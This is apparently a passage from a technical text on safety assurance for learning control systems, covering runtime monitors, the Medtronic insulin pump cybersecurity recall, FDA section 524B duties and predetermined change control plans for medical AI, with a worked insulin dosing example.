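Runtime assurance suits online learning because its guarantee does not depend on what the learned controller does, as with a warehouse robot's fixed boundary. One original purpose of the Simplex architecture was to update controllers safely while a system was running. Cofer says that ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft, similarly aims to let a complex component evolve without recertifying the whole vehicle.

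The guarantee still requires true sensor readings, an unchanged safe controller and a correct trigger set. Other evidence goes out of date sooner. Asaadi and colleagues warn that online learning can invalidate an accepted assurance case, and the probabilities that Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated apply only while the kinds of images stay the same. A detector that compares images with the training data also needs updating when the network learns from new images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that unfamiliar data can trigger retraining of both the network and its detector, and a revision of the safety case.

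Letting the detector learn during a mission would be risky, because an attacker could gradually teach it to accept false images. Attestation would also be less useful, since the detector's parameters would keep changing and there would be no fixed fingerprint to check them against. A more cautious design would let only the steering network learn, within limits agreed beforehand, and keep the monitor and safe controller fixed until engineers had tested new versions between missions. Collins Aerospace and its partners listed limits on learning during operation among their aims, but the TaxiNet experiments described here all used networks trained in advance.

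## Insulin pumps and medical AI whose changes are approved in advance

Unlike the taxiing aircraft, which could stop when its confidence was low, an automated insulin system cannot stop for long, because a patient who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers the insulin through a thin tube. The insulin changes the patient's glucose and therefore the next reading, forming a feedback loop.

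Real dosing algorithms are complicated, but a simple one could use the rule

dose = (G − T) / S − A,

where G is the measured glucose, T is the target, S is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and A is the insulin still active from earlier doses. Suppose T is 6 mmol/L, S is 2 mmol/L per unit and A is zero. A reading of 12 leads to a dose of 3 units. If the true level is 6 but an attacker makes the sensor report 10, the algorithm orders 2 units that the patient does not need. Glucose then falls towards 2 mmol/L, which can cause unconsciousness. Nobody can take the insulin back out, although a patient who notices in time can eat sugar.

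### Pumps that nobody could patch

An attacker may be able to command the pump directly, without deceiving the sensor. In June 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned of this in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*. The pumps communicated by radio with glucose meters and monitors, and a stranger nearby could also connect and change their settings. The stranger could make a pump deliver too much insulin, causing low blood sugar, or stop delivery, causing high blood sugar and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

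The FDA estimated that about 4,000 US patients were affected (American Hospital Association, 2019). According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, the FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, but knew of no reports of harm. That is limited reassurance, since an overdose caused by tampering could look like a patient's own mistake.

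The flaw affected every software version of the MiniMed 508 and several Paradigm models. Medtronic could not update the pumps, so it offered patients different ones. The FDA's recall record lists device design as the cause. It also shows that Medtronic wrote to customers again in January 2023, three and a half years after the first letter, presumably because it believed that some patients still had the old pumps.

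### Duties under section 524B

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets "connect" to include Bluetooth, other radio links and a USB port that only service staff use. A new pump with a radio link like the MiniMed's would probably be covered.

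The maker of such a device must:

- submit a plan to find and address vulnerabilities after sale "in a reasonable time", including a procedure for coordinated disclosure;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, such as update servers, are secure;
- make updates available, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
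- provide a software bill of materials that includes commercial and open-source components.

A maker could hardly meet the third duty with a pump that it cannot update. But the duties apply when a maker seeks authorisation for a new or modified device, so they do not automatically cover devices already in use. The law also sets no deadline in days. The maker proposes a schedule and justifies it to the FDA, which expects a surgical robot to need a shorter cycle than a connected thermometer.

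### Tests before sale and measurements afterwards

The FDA's guidance on how makers should show that they meet these duties is not binding, but Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check their practices against it.

The FDA's guidance recommends fuzzing, scans for known flaws, searches for built-in passwords, and attempts to combine several flaws into one attack. It also recommends that the maker submit a penetration test report giving the testers' expertise and independence, the test's scope and duration, and the methods and findings. If an outside company did the testing, the FDA wants its original report, which makes it harder for the maker to leave out embarrassing findings. The guidance sets no minimum duration for the test. UN Regulation 155, which covers cars, requires less detail.

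The FDA advises device makers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. It also advises them to explain how they would prevent an attack from harming many patients at once. The FDA does not think makers can use past incidents to estimate how likely an attack is, so it asks them to judge how easily someone could exploit each flaw.

After the sale, the FDA recommends further security tests at regular intervals, for example every year, and three measurements:

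- the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that the maker has patched;
- the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it;
- the time from a patch's release to its installation on all devices in use, as far as the maker knows.

The percentage of flaws patched and the average time to patch them are useful measures but easy to misread. Suppose a maker finds five flaws and patches four of them, after 20, 30, 40 and 150 days. It has patched 80%, in an average of 60 days. That average doesn't show that one patch took 150 days, and it leaves out the fifth flaw. If the maker patches the fifth flaw after 400 days, the average rises to 128 days even though patients are now safer. Reporting the age and severity of each open flaw would avoid this problem.

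The third measurement has a similar weakness, because one forgotten pump can delay complete installation indefinitely. The dates on which 50%, 90% and 99% of pumps had the patch would be more informative. Makers send the measurements to the FDA in applications and some annual reports, so patients choosing a pump may never see them.

### Authorising a change before it happens

A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for AI models that improve with retraining. The 2022 Act therefore also gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make specified changes later without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts,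 and the August 2025 edition keeps them.

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance the maker expects from each. It states how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all devices will change in the same way. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record this and not release it.
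3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

The maker has to compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version. If the maker checked only against the previous version, and the test allowed a drop of one percentage point each time, five updates could make the device five points worse without failing a test.

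The guidance also includes questions about what stops someone from maliciously adding or deleting training data, which cybersecurity checks the maker applies to updates, and whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version. This rollback ability needs protection too, because an attacker may want to reinstall a version with a known flaw.

### An update to a dosing algorithm

Suppose the FDA has authorised an automated insulin system with a plan that permits two changes. The maker may retrain the algorithm on more patients' data from the same sensor, and it may add support for a newer version of that sensor. The invented figures below show the share of time patients' glucose spends within and below the healthy range.

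| Measure | Original | Retrained | 95% interval for retrained version | Limit for the whole interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 70% | 73% | 71–75% | At least 68% | Pass |
| Time below range | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.9–2.7% | At most 2.5% | Fail |

The new algorithm controls glucose better overall, but it may leave patients with low glucose for longer than the plan allows. The maker therefore cannot release it under the plan. The maker also cannot keep repeating the test until the algorithm passes, because it would eventually pass by chance.

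After a later version passes both tests, the maker still has to decide which security tests to repeat. The FDA's guidance on change plans leaves the details to the protocol. The agency's cybersecurity guidance lists an algorithm change that keeps the same architecture and connections among the changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. If such a change needs a submission, the maker can provide much shorter security documents.

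This is reasonable for a small change to a formula but doubtful for a learned model, because retraining could change which false readings are most dangerous, as with traffic-sign detectors and robot planners. A cautious protocol would include the following tests.

| Change | New submission? | Security tests worth repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on data from the same sensor | No, if it follows the plan and passes | A new search for false readings that cause an overdose; attempts to install an altered update |
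| Support for the newer sensor | No, if it follows the plan and passes | The same tests, fuzzing of the sensor's messages, and attempts to connect a fake sensor |
| Retraining with a different method of establishing true glucose levels | Probably, because it departs from the protocol | The same tests as for any retraining |
| Remote dosing from a phone over the internet | Yes, because the plan does not cover it | A full penetration test of the phone app, servers and pump |
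| Use by young children whom the original authorisation excluded | Yes, because it changes who the device is for | A new search for dangerous readings, using children's insulin needs |

The third row follows the FDA's hypothetical example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer makes a permitted change but cannot use the reference standard specified in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to seize it.

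### Few plans, and little evidence about security

The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. This breakdown does not show whether any of the plans covered automated insulin dosing. The FDA had authorised more than 1,400 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to *Vibe Medicine* (2026), but the 2024 percentage may not hold for all of them because many were authorised earlier.

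The same study found mentions of cybersecurity for 91 of the 168 devices (54.2%). This figure does not measure how well makers meet their duties, because a maker may test a device thoroughly without saying so, or mention cybersecurity after doing very little. Patching times and penetration test reports would be much better evidence.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, has been changed under a plan approved in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, which measure how well it recognises people with and without the disease. The maker ensured that no patient's data appeared in more than one dataset and checked that the update did not perform worse for particular groups. These steps guard well against accidental errors. However, unlike Fibresolve, which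 gives doctors information, an insulin system acts on the body without waiting for a doctor.

### The attacker is not bound by the plan

Fixing the pass marks in advance prevents a maker from choosing easier ones after seeing the results. It also gives the FDA a chance to object before patients receive an update. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without plans approved in advance, repeated reviews could delay improvements to surgical AI. The same applies to insulin dosing, where a delayed improvement could lead to more episodes of low blood sugar.

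The main weakness is that the FDA wants test data to represent the patients who will use the device, but an attacker can choose unusual readings. A retrained algorithm could therefore pass every clinical test and still be easier than the old one to manipulate into giving an overdose. The maker could reduce this risk by adding a security pass mark, such as a limit on the size of the overdose that testers can cause in two weeks by controlling the sensor.

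The plan also depends on the maker foreseeing which changes it will need. Suppose researchers discover a way to forge the sensor's readings, and the best defence is to add a second sensor. If the plan does not include that change, the maker may have to submit it for review, and the pumps could remain exposed in the meantime. Makers can reduce this risk by including likely defensive changes in the plan.

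Section 524B partly fills this gap by requiring makers to watch for new vulnerabilities even when they have changed nothing. A newly published attack on glucose sensors should therefore prompt a new search for dangerous readings, even if the next retraining is months away.

### Models that keep learning

The FDA will consider plans for devices that use online learning, which it calls "continuous learning" when software updates a model automatically. It regards such devices as more complex, suggests limiting what the automatic updates may change, and advises makers to discuss their plans with the agency before applying. Most authorised AI devices still use fixed algorithms, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

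If a model changes every day, people cannot review each version, so software has to do some of the checking. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses the use of language models as judges of medical AI. The FDA's guidance on plans for pre-approved changes sets no validation thresholds for such judges, and in a 2026 discussion paper the agency asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor. An insulin system could use simpler checks, such as running each new version on stored patient records before it controls the pump.

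A fixed boundary can also limit the damage if an attacker corrupts what the system learns. Suppose the system in the dosing example above may adjust S, the effect of one unit, to suit each patient. The true value is 2, but false readings gradually lead the system to set it to 1. At a glucose level of 12, the system then orders (12 − 6)/1 = 6 units instead of 3, which by the same arithmetic would lower glucose to zero. If fixed software keeps S between 1.6 and 2.4, the largest dose at this glucose level is 6/1.6 = 3.75 units. Glucose then falls to 4.5 mmol/L, below the target but still within the healthy range.

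The boundary protects only against a wrong value of S. An attacker who forges the current reading can still cause an overdose, so the pump also needs a fixed limit on the total dose. If S stays at its boundary for several days, the system could ask the patient for a finger-prick test, which measures glucose without using the sensor.
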